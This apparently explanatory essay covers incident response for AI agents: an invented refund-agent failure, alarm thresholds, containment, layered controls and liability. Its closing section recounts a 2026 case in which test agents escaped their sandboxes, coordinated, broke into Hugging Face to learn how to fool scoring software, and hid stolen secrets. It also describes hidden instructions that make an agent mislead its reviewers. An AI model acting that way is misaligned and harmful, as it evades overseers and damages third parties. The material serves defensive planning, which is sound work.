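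In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a security team discovers at 5 a.m. that requests to its company's model have been tampered with. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team lead consults the company's plan and shuts the model down without them. The team later finds that the model itself had hijacked users' requests to get more computing power. The scenario ends well because the plan had already given the lead the authority to shut the model down.

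Preparation also includes a fallback, a way to keep working without the agent. The shop needs people who know how to process a refund by hand and still have the system access to do it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers' contracts with customers to include fallbacks and to let the developer restrict the model in an emergency. Without these terms, a developer could feel pressure to switch a dangerous model back on to meet a minimum uptime guarantee.

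The NIST guide covers only cybersecurity events, and nobody has broken into the shop. Staff who apply its definition strictly might see no attack or breach of security policy in the extra refunds, and never declare an incident. The shop needs its own criterion, such as the agent having moved money or sent messages when it shouldn't have, whether or not anyone attacked it. Microsoft similarly warns on its security blog that if an organisation has no categories for harms such as dangerous instructions, staff will file those incidents under "other" and learn little from them.

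### Noticing the failure

An alarm on the number of refunds per hour would be simple to build. The difficulty is where to set it, since refunds vary from hour to hour even when nothing is wrong. If they arrive independently at an average of 30 an hour, an alarm set to go off above 45 gives a false alarm about once in ten days. During the failure, when the average is 50, it goes off in about 73% of hours, so it will usually catch the problem within two. Raising the threshold to 55 practically eliminates false alarms, but the alarm then takes between four and five hours on average to go off, which costs the shop several thousand dollars more. (A real shop has busy and quiet hours, so it would compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.)

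Too many false alarms cause alert fatigue, the security team's version of approval fatigue. O'Brien and colleagues suggest grading both alarms and responses. A mild alarm might trigger an extra filter or a human review, while only a strong one would take the model out of service. They also suggest automating the response where people are too slow and letting staff act on their own judgement, because nobody can set thresholds for failures they haven't thought of.

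When the alarm goes off at 8 p.m., the support lead takes 10 refunds from the last hour and compares them with the warehouse's record of parcels received. Four of the 10 have no matching parcel. The check takes five minutes and provides strong enough evidence to act on. It is also independent of the agent, which had written in its notes that each customer had started a return.

Some failures would never set off this alarm. If the agent paid only two wrong refunds an hour, the total would be 32 instead of 30, well within the normal variation. Customers would have little reason to complain about receiving money they weren't owed. At $120 an hour, this failure would cost $172,800 over 60 days, more than twice as much as the bad weekend. To find it, someone would have to check a random sample of refunds that look normal. With one refund in 16 wrong, a daily check of 20 has a 72% chance of including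 at least one of them, so the shop would probably find out within a day or two.

Conventional security monitoring tracks activity such as network traffic and logins, and would show nothing unusual in either case. Microsoft lists signals that matter more for AI systems, including unusual patterns of output, a rise in user reports and unexpected behaviour after an update. It says many organisations don't yet collect these signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

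### Stopping the harm and what that costs

Microsoft advises organisations to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. In the first hour, responders aim to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for the wider pattern and extend these measures to thousands of related items, mostly through automation. They then make a lasting fix to the model, the filters or the surrounding system, which can take longer because the first two stages have made it less urgent.

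On Friday evening, the support lead doesn't yet know why the agent is paying too many refunds, so some of the available measures are much more likely to work than others.

| Measure | Effect on the wrong refunds | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's right to pay refunds | Stops new ones | Two extra people process refunds | The agent keeps promising customers money |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Stops new ones | The agent can't look up orders either | Other programs that share the key stop working |
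| Switch to the previous model | Depends on the cause | Poorer answers | The shop believes it has solved the problem |
| Hand all conversations to staff | Stops new ones | Long queues, since the agent handles hundreds of conversations an hour | Staff no longer know the procedure |
| Shut the agent down with no replacement | Stops new ones | Customers get no answers at all | Payments already in the queue still go out |

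Removing the agent's right to pay refunds is the best choice here, because it works whatever the cause and customers can still track their parcels. The lead also has to add a notice that refunds will take longer, or the agent may keep telling customers that their money is on its way. If the agent had been reading other customers' addresses, revoking its credentials would have been better, even though this would also have stopped the order look-ups.

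How much these measures disrupt a business depends on earlier decisions about access. A shop that gave the agent a separate key for refunds can revoke only that key. If the agent, the warehouse and the accounts share one administrator key, revoking it could stop the whole business.

Developers of hosted models have a similar range of options, which O'Brien and colleagues sort into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. A developer can combine them. In one scenario, the company lowers everyone's hourly limit on prompts except for approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services. In another, it cuts off even its trusted customers because the attackers are skilled enough to break into their accounts. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage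 frontier AI risks* (2024), which draws on the same proposal, stresses that these measures depend on continuous logging and monitoring, and on thresholds for when to use them.

Full shutdown is the most reliable of these options and the one a company will be most reluctant to use. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer once other people's products run on their models. In some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths, and customers who lose their service may move to a less cautious competitor.

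Sometimes an organisation chooses to delay containment. If the extra refunds were going to fraudsters, the shop might want to watch them to find out who they are. The delay would cost $1,200 an hour, so the shop would need to learn something valuable fairly quickly. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to talk to the legal department before delaying containment, and warn that an attacker may use the time to get further into the system.

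### Why the cause is hard to find

In ordinary software, an engineer can usually repeat the steps that led to an error, fix the code and confirm that the error is gone. But a language model can give different answers to the same request, so one correct answer doesn't show that the problem is fixed. If the shop's agent wrongly pays requests like Friday's one time in five, an engineer who reruns one of them will see the agent correctly refuse 80% of the time, even if nothing has been fixed.

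The engineers therefore need to compare rates. Three things could have contributed to the failure. The shop moved to a new version of the model on Thursday. At 6 p.m. on Friday, somebody in marketing added a sentence to the returns policy saying customers shouldn't have to wait for their money. The delivery tool has always reported "return started" as soon as a customer prints a label, well before the parcel arrives.

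The engineers take 100 requests from customers who had only printed a label and run them under different conditions. With the old model and the old policy, the agent makes no wrong payments. Changing only the model produces one, changing only the policy produces two, and changing both produces 20. If the tool waits until the warehouse has scanned the parcel, the number of wrong payments drops to zero, even with the new model and policy.

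Each component did roughly what its makers intended, and there is no single defect here of the sort an engineer would expect in a faulty program. Microsoft warns that an investigation of an AI incident may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one cause, and that responders shouldn't wait for certainty before acting.

These results also show that if the support lead had gone back to the old model on Friday evening and done nothing else, wrong refunds would have fallen from 20 an hour to about two. The alarm would have stopped and everyone would have gone home, but the slower failure would have continued, costing the shop $172,800 in 60 days.

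### Logs and privacy

To repeat Friday's requests, the engineers need to know what each customer wrote, which policy text the agent read and what the delivery tool reported. The shop may not have kept these records. Companies often have good privacy reasons to log little of what people type to an AI system, delete it soon and remove names. Microsoft points out that these choices leave investigators with less evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system, and recommends resolving the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

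Much of the data the engineers need isn't personal. The shop can keep the version numbers of the model, the policy and the tool for years without storing anything about a customer. It could keep the messages for 30 days and let only investigators open them. That would be long enough to investigate the bad weekend, but if somebody found the quieter failure on day 60, half of the relevant messages would be gone.

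Customers of large AI companies also depend on what those companies' products record. TechInformed (2026) reports that Microsoft published a playbook in June 2026 for reconstructing incidents involving its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services. Microsoft said that security teams were already investigating cases of prompt injection and unexpected access to data, and that organisations were adding AI services faster than most security teams could update their plans.

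### Retraining a filter after a new attack

Suppose instead that fraudsters discovered that the agent pays anyone who poses as a courier reporting a lost parcel. The shop could block the exact wording within minutes, but the fraudsters would then change a few words. This is why Microsoft calls block lists necessary in the first hours but bound to fail as a permanent solution.

A faster version of the lasting fix is to retrain the filter on the attack. Staff collect a dozen of the fraudulent messages and use a language model to write several thousand variations with different wording and in other languages. They train the filter on these along with a large sample of ordinary requests, then test it on messages it hasn't seen. This can be quick because the filter is usually much smaller than the agent's main model, which doesn't need to change.

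A filter trained in a hurry may also block customers who really have lost a parcel. Before switching the filter on, the shop should measure how often it does this, and it should probably send blocked messages to a person for the first few days.

### Restoring the system and undoing the effects

The shop can restore Friday's returns policy in a minute. But restoring a system changes only what is inside it, so this does not reverse the 1,300 payments the shop has sent out by Monday.

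Restoring the payments database to 6 p.m. on Friday would make things worse. The bank would still have paid the money, but the shop would have deleted its record of who received it, along with a weekend's genuine orders. The bookkeeper should leave the database alone and add correcting entries as the money comes back.

The shop has to ask customers to return the money. Some will have posted their parcels since printing the label, so staff have to check the warehouse records again before writing to anyone. If customers returned 30% of the $78,000, the shop would recover $23,400 and lose the rest. It may decide not to pursue small amounts from regular customers. The agent also sent a confirmation email with every refund. The shop can send a correction, but 1,300 people will already have read the original.

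Recovery may be impossible once dangerous information has been released. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The developer can contain the incident by closing the user's account in time. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, and the developer can only make a similar incident less likely by restricting access and changing the model. The recovery time is then unlimited, and the formula for the loss doesn't help.

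### Withdrawing the model itself

A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer, or by a cloud company on the developer's behalf, and every request goes through them. The developer can therefore quickly cut off one customer, restore an earlier version for everyone or withdraw the model. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which runs on users' own machines. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and someone misusing the model won't. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposal because most of its measures would be unenforceable. Those measures would be equally unenforceable for a stolen copy of a closed model. The developer also can't count on business partners who legitimately hold the weights to follow its decisions unless their contracts require it.

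If the shop uses an open-weight model, it can keep the old version and go back to it at any time, whereas the developer of a hosted model may have retired the version the shop wants. A hosted model can also become unavailable because of somebody else's incident. But the supplier of a hosted model can fix a dangerous fault for all its customers at once. Going back isn't always simple with either kind of model, because an older version may not accept prompts as long as those the shop now uses.

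### Starting again and learning from the failure

On Monday the engineers change the delivery tool so that a return counts only when the warehouse has scanned the parcel. They run 300 of the difficult requests and find no wrong payments. With 95% confidence, this rules out an error rate above 1% on such requests, but not a smaller one.

The head of customer service uses these test results to decide whether the agent may pay refunds again. A cautious restart would let the agent pay up to $20 at first, while staff compare a sample of refunds with the warehouse records. Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period after every stage of a repair and testing it under varied conditions, because one successful test is weaker evidence for an AI system than for ordinary software. O'Brien and colleagues set much stricter requirements for a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe.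 They want outside auditors and red teams involved, and accept that the developer may have to retire the model permanently.

Temporary measures need an end date. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each one should last, for example a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. If the shop leaves two people processing every refund by hand for months, they will probably start approving refunds without looking, as the reviewers in the approval studies did.

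The shop then writes an after-action report on what happened, how people responded and what they learned. O'Brien and colleagues would also ask why the earlier checks missed the problem. The engineers had tested the new model on Thursday with the old policy, under which the fault hardly showed. Nobody tested the agent again on Friday because changing a sentence in a policy document didn't look like a change to the software. From now on, the shop could run the same 100 requests after every edit to anything the agent reads.

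Some lessons can't wait for the report. The shop has a second agent that handles exchanges, and it uses the same delivery tool. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing findings as soon as people make them, so the team responsible for exchanges should hear about the misleading "return started" message on the day the engineers discover it. (Some incidents also have to be reported to authorities, depending on the law.)

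Large companies do this work on a different scale. Microsoft wrote incident playbooks for 13 topics in 2025, and its security response centre processed more than 11,000 submissions that year. Each submission is a report of a possible problem, so the total isn't a count of incidents. Microsoft doesn't publish its times to detect or contain incidents with these figures.

Microsoft's security blog also discusses the strain on responders. People who investigate AI abuse may have to look at violent or exploitative material for days, which harms them and eventually their judgement. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks, proper handovers and methods borrowed from content moderators. A weekend of wrong refunds is less distressing, but staff who are tired from working through it are also more likely to restart the agent too early.

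### How many organisations could stop an AI system

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. In a separate ISACA (2026) release on the European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% expected to do it within half an hour.

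ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% didn't know whether one existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of respondents thought they could halt an AI system within an hour but didn't report a regularly tested process for doing so. Only 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 20% didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

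ISACA sells AI courses and credentials to the people it surveyed, so it benefits from findings that they are unprepared. The poll also counts individuals, several of whom may work for the same employer. An auditor who doesn't know how to stop an AI system may have a colleague who does, so the 56% is not the share of organisations that would be unable to act. The respondents' ignorance is still a warning, because whoever sees an alarm outside office hours has to know what to do or whom to call.

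A shop can run a drill to measure how long it takes to contain a failure. On a quiet morning, without warning the support lead, the manager announces that the AI agent is paying wrong refunds and starts a stopwatch. The lead has to remove the agent's right to pay refunds, confirm that a test refund fails, and get two people to process the real ones by hand. If this takes 90 minutes because the only engineer with the necessary rights is on a train, the shop knows its time to contain and has a good reason to give someone else those rights before the next weekend.

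## How the four kinds of control combine

To decide whether to improve its guardrail, access limits, reviewers or responders first, a company needs to know how they work together as well as how well each one works. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the Swiss cheese model of accidents to explain defence in depth, the stacking of safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

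### Expected loss with several controls

If each control stops a known share of the harmful attempts that reach it, the expected loss is:

expected loss = N × g × a × h × L

Here N is the number of harmful attempts, and g, a and h are the shares that get past the guardrail, the access limits and human approval. L is the average loss per failure. When damage builds up steadily, L is the loss per hour times the hours until someone contains the failure.

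At a hypothetical company, AI agents face 100 harmful attempts a month, mostly instructions that attackers have hidden in emails. The guardrail stops 90% of them, which leaves 10. Access limits stop 60% of those, which leaves four, and human approval stops half of the rest, so two succeed. Each successful attempt costs $1,000 an hour and runs for 48 hours before the company contains it, so the company loses $96,000 a month.

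| | Failures a month | Loss per failure | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present controls | 2 | $48,000 | $96,000 |
| Containment in 4 hours | 2 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Guardrail that stops 95% | 1 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Both improvements | 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Faster containment helps much more here because it cuts the duration to a twelfth, whereas the better guardrail only halves the number of failures. To match four-hour containment, the guardrail would have to stop about 99.2% of attempts.

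The ranking reverses when the harm is immediate and irreversible. Suppose each success instantly publishes a batch of medical records and does $1 million of permanent damage, so that the company now loses $2 million a month. Containing the failure in four hours saves nothing because the records are already public, but the better guardrail saves $1 million a month.

### When one fault defeats several controls

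The example assumed that reviewers catch half of what the guardrail and the access limits let through. But suppose the guardrail and the reviewers both rely on the agent's own summary of what it is about to do. A hidden instruction that makes the agent write a misleading summary will then get past both, which is called a common-cause failure. The reviewers stop none of the attempts that the guardrail missed, so four succeed each month instead of two, and the loss doubles to $192,000.

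Testing the two controls separately would not reveal that their misses overlap. If testers showed the reviewer all 100 attempts, the reviewer might still stop 50, but all 50 would be among the 90 that the guardrail stops. The reviewer would then add nothing, even though the correlation between the two controls' misses is only one third.

Dung and Mai give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as one would alone. Real systems lie somewhere between, and even a small shared weakness can cause most of the joint failures. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each safeguard's 10% failure rate comes from a fault that disables every safeguard at once. Three such safeguards then fail together about 1.07% of the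 time and ten about 1.00%, so the money for the other seven would be better spent on finding the shared fault.

Engineers in other fields have seen a single accident defeat several safeguards at once, in machines far simpler than AI systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms, carried by an aircraft that broke up in the air. The break-up made two of the mechanisms useless, and the fall disengaged a third.

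For AI, most evidence of shared faults concerns training methods. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making models safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three relatively cheap methods shared almost all of their potential failure conditions: training on people's ratings, training on another model's ratings, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The analysis is theoretical and exploratory, and it doesn't cover access limits, human approval or response. The paper also cites an experiment in which several standard training methods, used together, could fail to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

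Using AI systems to check each other carries the same risk. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If similar models write, defend and test a program, the one that writes it may introduce a flaw that the others are likely to miss.

People and software can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's coding study, the human testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated classifier let through. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The most likely explanation is that some commands are hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

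A less reliable control can therefore be the better choice if it fails in different circumstances, as Dung and Mai recommend for research on safety methods. Suppose the invented company could replace its reviewers with a second filter that stops 80% of attempts when tested alone. If this filter resembles the first one, it might stop only 20% of the four attempts that reach it each month, and 3.2 would succeed. The reviewers stop half, so only two succeed.

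Response capacity can also share faults with prevention. An alarm that relies on the agent's own reports won't go off when those reports are false, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to switch the alarm off. If the company's alarm uses separate records and the company can contain failures within four hours, it loses $16,000 a month even when approval catches nothing.

### Complements and substitutes

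People usually call prevention and response complementary because one covers gaps in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word this way when it describes societal resilience as an extra layer of defence in depth. Economists use the word more narrowly, for two things where having more of one makes the other more valuable, like printers and ink. If having more of one makes the other less valuable, they are substitutes.

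For the invented company, a better guardrail and faster containment are substitutes, because each saves less when the company already has the other. Containment in four hours saves $88,000 a month with the present guardrail, but only $44,000 with the better one. The better guardrail saves $48,000 a month when containment is slow, but only $4,000 when it takes four hours.

This matters when the company has to pay for the improvements, because one that is worth buying alone may not be worth adding to another. Suppose faster containment needs an on-call team at $30,000 a month, and the better guardrail costs $10,000. The company gains a net $58,000 a month if it buys only the team, $38,000 if it buys only the guardrail, and $52,000 if it buys both. Adding the guardrail to the team therefore leaves the company $6,000 a month worse off.

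The two kinds of spending are usually called self-protection and self-insurance, names the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave them in 1972. Self-protection, such as a better door lock, makes a loss less likely, while self-insurance, such as keeping copies of family papers at a relative's house, makes a loss smaller if it happens. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026) reports their finding that self-insurance and ordinary insurance tend to be substitutes, whereas self-protection and ordinary insurance can be substitutes or complements. An insurer that charges less to customers with good locks, for instance, gives them a reason to buy both.

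Guardrails are mainly self-protection and response capacity is mainly self-insurance, but access limits are often both. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) notes that security measures commonly change both the probability and the size of a loss, so Ehrlich and Becker's distinction is more useful in some cases than in others. If the company's access limits also halved the hourly damage, its monthly loss would fall from $96,000 to $48,000 with the same number of failures.

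Prevention can also improve response. A small team might contain two incidents a month in four hours each, but 20 would form a queue, and the later ones would run much longer. This is the overload that Wildavsky expected from relying on resilience alone. But a team that sees an incident only once a year may forget what to do, which is one reason to hold drills.

A better guardrail may make human approval less effective, because reviewers who see fewer harmful requests have less reason to stay alert. If the 95% guardrail caused the reviewers' catch rate to fall from 50% to 25%, 1.5 attempts would succeed each month instead of one, and the company would get only half the expected benefit.

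### Safety rules and liability

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar combination on a larger scale. A safety rule applies before an accident, while liability makes whoever caused the accident pay afterwards. Liability differs from response capacity because a court award doesn't stop an agent. But liability gives a company reasons to invest in both prevention and response, because a failure that ends after four hours usually leaves less damage to pay for than one that runs longer.

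*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two methods, alone and together. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it might do, but the regulator knows only the average and has to set one standard for everyone. Firms that could do little harm then spend too much on precaution, and the most dangerous firms spend too little. Liability lets each firm use its own knowledge, but a firm that might escape a lawsuit, or could not pay the full damages, will take too little care.

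An invented case shows how the two combine. Firm A's agent could cause $100,000 of harm and Firm B's could cause $900,000. The chance of an accident is 1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is the firm's spending on precaution in thousands of dollars. Victims sue successfully 64% of the time, and both firms can afford to pay.

| | Firm A spends | Firm B spends | Total cost of precaution and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
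| Best possible | $9,000 | $29,000 | $78,000 |
| The best single rule, without liability | $21,400 | $21,400 | $87,400 |
| Liability, without a rule | $7,000 | $23,000 | $80,000 |
| Liability and a minimum of $9,000 | $9,000 | $23,000 | $79,500 |

With liability in place, the regulator can set the minimum at $9,000 instead of $21,400. The threat of a lawsuit already makes Firm B spend more than $21,400, so the minimum only has to raise Firm A's spending. Shavell describes liability as taking up the "slack" left by the lower standard. This works only if the threat is strong enough. If neither firm had more than $100,000, liability would get Firm B to spend just $7,000, and the regulator would have to return to the $21,400 minimum.

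*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Under negligence law, a firm pays only if its precautions fell short of the standard a court later applies, and it cannot be sure in advance what that standard will be. In the paper's model, firms that are very unsure of the standard take too little care, while firms that are almost sure take slightly too much, to be safe. A minimum rule therefore helps when firms are very unsure and makes matters worse when they are almost sure.

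Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and AI agents probably belong in the same group today. They also find that when a rule and liability are used together, the rule should normally require less than the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, later pointed out that the argument needed one more, mild assumption.

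Both models support combining measures that act before and after harm, but neither supports relaxing rules before the later measures exist. A government that expects lawsuits to make up for a weak safety standard needs to know that victims can trace the harm, bring a case and collect damages. Kolstad and colleagues suggest that rules might have to be used alone where a lawsuit has no chance of success, for example when a harm is so new that nobody yet understands its effects, but people suspect they could be catastrophic.

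### Whether planning for failure weakens prevention

Critics of planning for failure can object that managers may tolerate a poor guardrail if they know a response team will handle the failures. This resembles what economists call moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Green similarly objects that human oversight creates a false sense of security.

Spending less on prevention is sometimes the right choice. Once the hypothetical company has its on-call team, the better guardrail costs $10,000 a month and saves only $4,000, so the company is right not to buy it if no other losses are at stake.

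But the same guardrail often protects against several kinds of harm. Suppose the company also faces one attempt a month to publish medical records. This attempt has the same chance of getting through all three preventive controls, and would cause a loss of $1 million if it did. The expected loss from it is $20,000 with the present guardrail and $10,000 with the better one. The better guardrail now saves $14,000 a month across both kinds of harm, and is worth buying even with the fastest responders. A manager who judged it only by the incidents that responders had handled well would wrongly reject it.

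In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) show how a government could make this kind of mistake without any insurer to exploit. They imagine an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer or stockpile food to make them less harmful. Without dikes, it floods every other year, so islanders who want 30 tonnes of food for the flood year have to save all 30 in the dry year before it. Dikes six feet high reduce floods to one every six years, so the islanders need to save only six tonnes in each of the five dry years.

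The dikes therefore save 24 tonnes in every dry year. But suppose one department builds dikes and another runs a stockpile that keeps people as well off in flood years as in dry ones. The dike builders then see no harm from floods, so they have no reason to build. In the simplest version of Ihori and McGuire's model, with stockpiling at a fair and constant price, protection falls to zero. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard, because the island itself bears the extra loss. The abstract of the later published version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, attributes the problem to "myopic bureaucracies".

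This is a mathematical result rather than evidence of what governments do, but companies often divide responsibility in a similar way. A product team may run the agent while the security team pays to clean up the incidents it causes. The remedy is to charge the team that chose the guardrail for the full cost of each incident, including the responders' time.

Insurance can also be designed to keep some of the incentive to prevent incidents. If an insurer repaid all of the invented company's $96,000 monthly loss and charged the same premium whatever the company did, a better guardrail would save the company nothing. If the company instead paid the first $15,000 of each incident, preventing one incident a month would save it $15,000, enough to justify the $10,000 guardrail. Muermann and Kunreuther make a related case for such deductibles. In their model, people invest too little in protection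 because some of the benefit goes to others they might otherwise infect, and deductibles partly correct this.

The evidence from practice is less clear than the models. Road deaths fell as seatbelts and crumple zones made crashes easier to survive, so drivers evidently did not become reckless enough to cancel all the gains. But other safety measures also contributed, so we can't tell from the fall how much extra risk, if any, belted drivers took.

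People also neglect prevention when they have no safety net. Kunreuther's *The Economics of Protection Against Low Probability Events* describes a growing literature on people who fail to protect themselves against events they consider unlikely, even when the damage could be severe. Some firms were also slow to offer or promote protective measures. If managers ignore a danger because they don't expect it to happen, refusing to plan for it is unlikely to make them more careful. Planning might even help, because a team that works out the cost of an incident can show that figure to whoever pays for the guardrail.

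The moral hazard objection is strongest where response can do least to limit the harm. If having an on-call team led the invented company to switch off its guardrail altogether, 20 attempts a month would succeed, costing $4,000 each and $80,000 in total. That is less than the $96,000 it lost with a working guardrail and slow containment, but the $30,000 for the team would bring the total to $110,000, and attackers would probably try more often. If all 100 attempts instead involved medical records that the attacker publishes instantly, switching off the guardrail would raise the monthly loss from $2 million to $20 million.

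### What decides the mix

Reversibility matters most, because money and effort spent after the event are worth little if they can't restore what was lost. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) showed that a rational person will usually buy less than full insurance for irreplaceable things such as good health, family photographs and the life of a child, even at a fair price, because money doesn't replace them. A parent may buy no insurance on a child's life and still pay a great deal for a safer car.

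A company that bases its prevention budget on the compensation it expects to pay can spend far too little where people could die. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that liability alone is inefficient when victims can't be fully compensated, and that the best policy may combine liability with safety rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats extinction as something people can only prevent, because rebuilding institutions could not reverse it.

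Even when the loss is only money, prevention is worth more if nobody can share the loss. Cook and Graham cite Richard Zeckhauser's example of a community without fire insurance. It might sensibly pay $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents a single $10,000 fire, because a $10,000 loss could ruin one household, while each household can afford its share of the $12,000. If the households could insure one another, the risk of ruin would no longer justify the price of the fire engine.

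When harm happens quickly, containing it somewhat faster may achieve nothing. Suppose that after each failure at the invented company, an intruder copies files, causing $1,000 of damage an hour, and has them all after six hours. Cutting containment time from 48 hours to 24 saves nothing, while cutting it to four hours saves $2,000 of the $6,000. Before paying for a faster response, the company needs to know how long the damage takes. If it takes seconds, only an automatic response or prevention will help.

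Harms that are hard to detect cause a different problem, because the company's estimate of $8,000 a month with fast containment assumes that somebody notices every failure. If one failure in 10 goes unnoticed and runs for 30 days, at a cost of $720,000, the true average is about $151,000 a month, nearly all of it from failures that the responders never hear about. Adding responders would not reduce that cost, but random checks of apparently normal work would, as would a better guardrail, which halves both hidden and visible failures.

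The last consideration is how far the company trusts its own figures. Guardrail testing has shown that a single new jailbreak can make a filter far less effective overnight. Suppose the guardrail stops 90% of attempts in a good month but only 70% in a bad one. With containment in 48 hours, the monthly loss is $96,000 or $288,000. With containment in four hours, it is $8,000 or $24,000, so an error in the estimate costs much less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also considers incident response most important where prevention is difficult, and expects some incidents even with safeguards in place.

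Fast response gives no such protection for the medical records, where the loss is $2 million in a good month and $6 million in a bad one. If the agent can do its job without those records, the company can remove its access to them, and then it doesn't matter which estimate of the guardrail was right.

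## How the controls performed in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. Both companies later published technical accounts, and outside researchers examined many of the agents' own records, so readers can follow the failure and the response almost hour by hour. Accounts of two other cases from the same year, one at Anthropic and one at an Australian government portal, are less detailed but show how long such a failure can go unnoticed.

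### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off some of its usual guardrails to measure the models' full abilities. A research model it never intended to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

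Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the scoring software. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

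| Date (UTC) | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's research environment, and around then an OpenAI team notices some of this | Failure, first detection |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; responders trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue | Detection without containment |
| 4–6 July | The agents overload a shared internal service; OpenAI finds that they control it, rebuilds it and tells its maker about the flaw | Partial containment and repair |
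| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | Restart |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, six minutes after midnight | Second failure |
| 11 July | Agents take the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems | Harm |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts network access; the agents' last action is at 14:14 | Containment by the victim |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Public notice |
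| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI, which starts stopping the tests | Detection and containment |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Notice to the victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident | Public notice |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | Further containment |

### How Hugging Face responded

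Hugging Face found the intruders itself, using a language model that sorts through security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen keys and informed law enforcement. About 58 hours passed between the first theft of production secrets and the agents' last recorded action, so detection and containment together took at most that long.

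Hugging Face could have responded faster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later and more detailed report, says that several security tools detected signs of the attack while it was under way. But Hugging Face didn't raise the priority of these alerts, and nobody connected them in time. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

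The agents gained administrator rights over several groups of machines about 18 hours after the first theft, and downloaded private source code at about 44 hours. A response within 18 hours could have prevented the widest access, and one within 44 hours could still have stopped the download. Hugging Face could replace the stolen keys afterwards, but it couldn't undo the copying of its code.

Closing one route at a time did not work well because the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The defenders also had trouble identifying what the agents had taken. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded the rest. Replacing only those secrets would have left the other three-quarters usable.

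Guardrails made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first gave the attack logs to leading hosted models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack commands. The company then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says would usually have taken days. It advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

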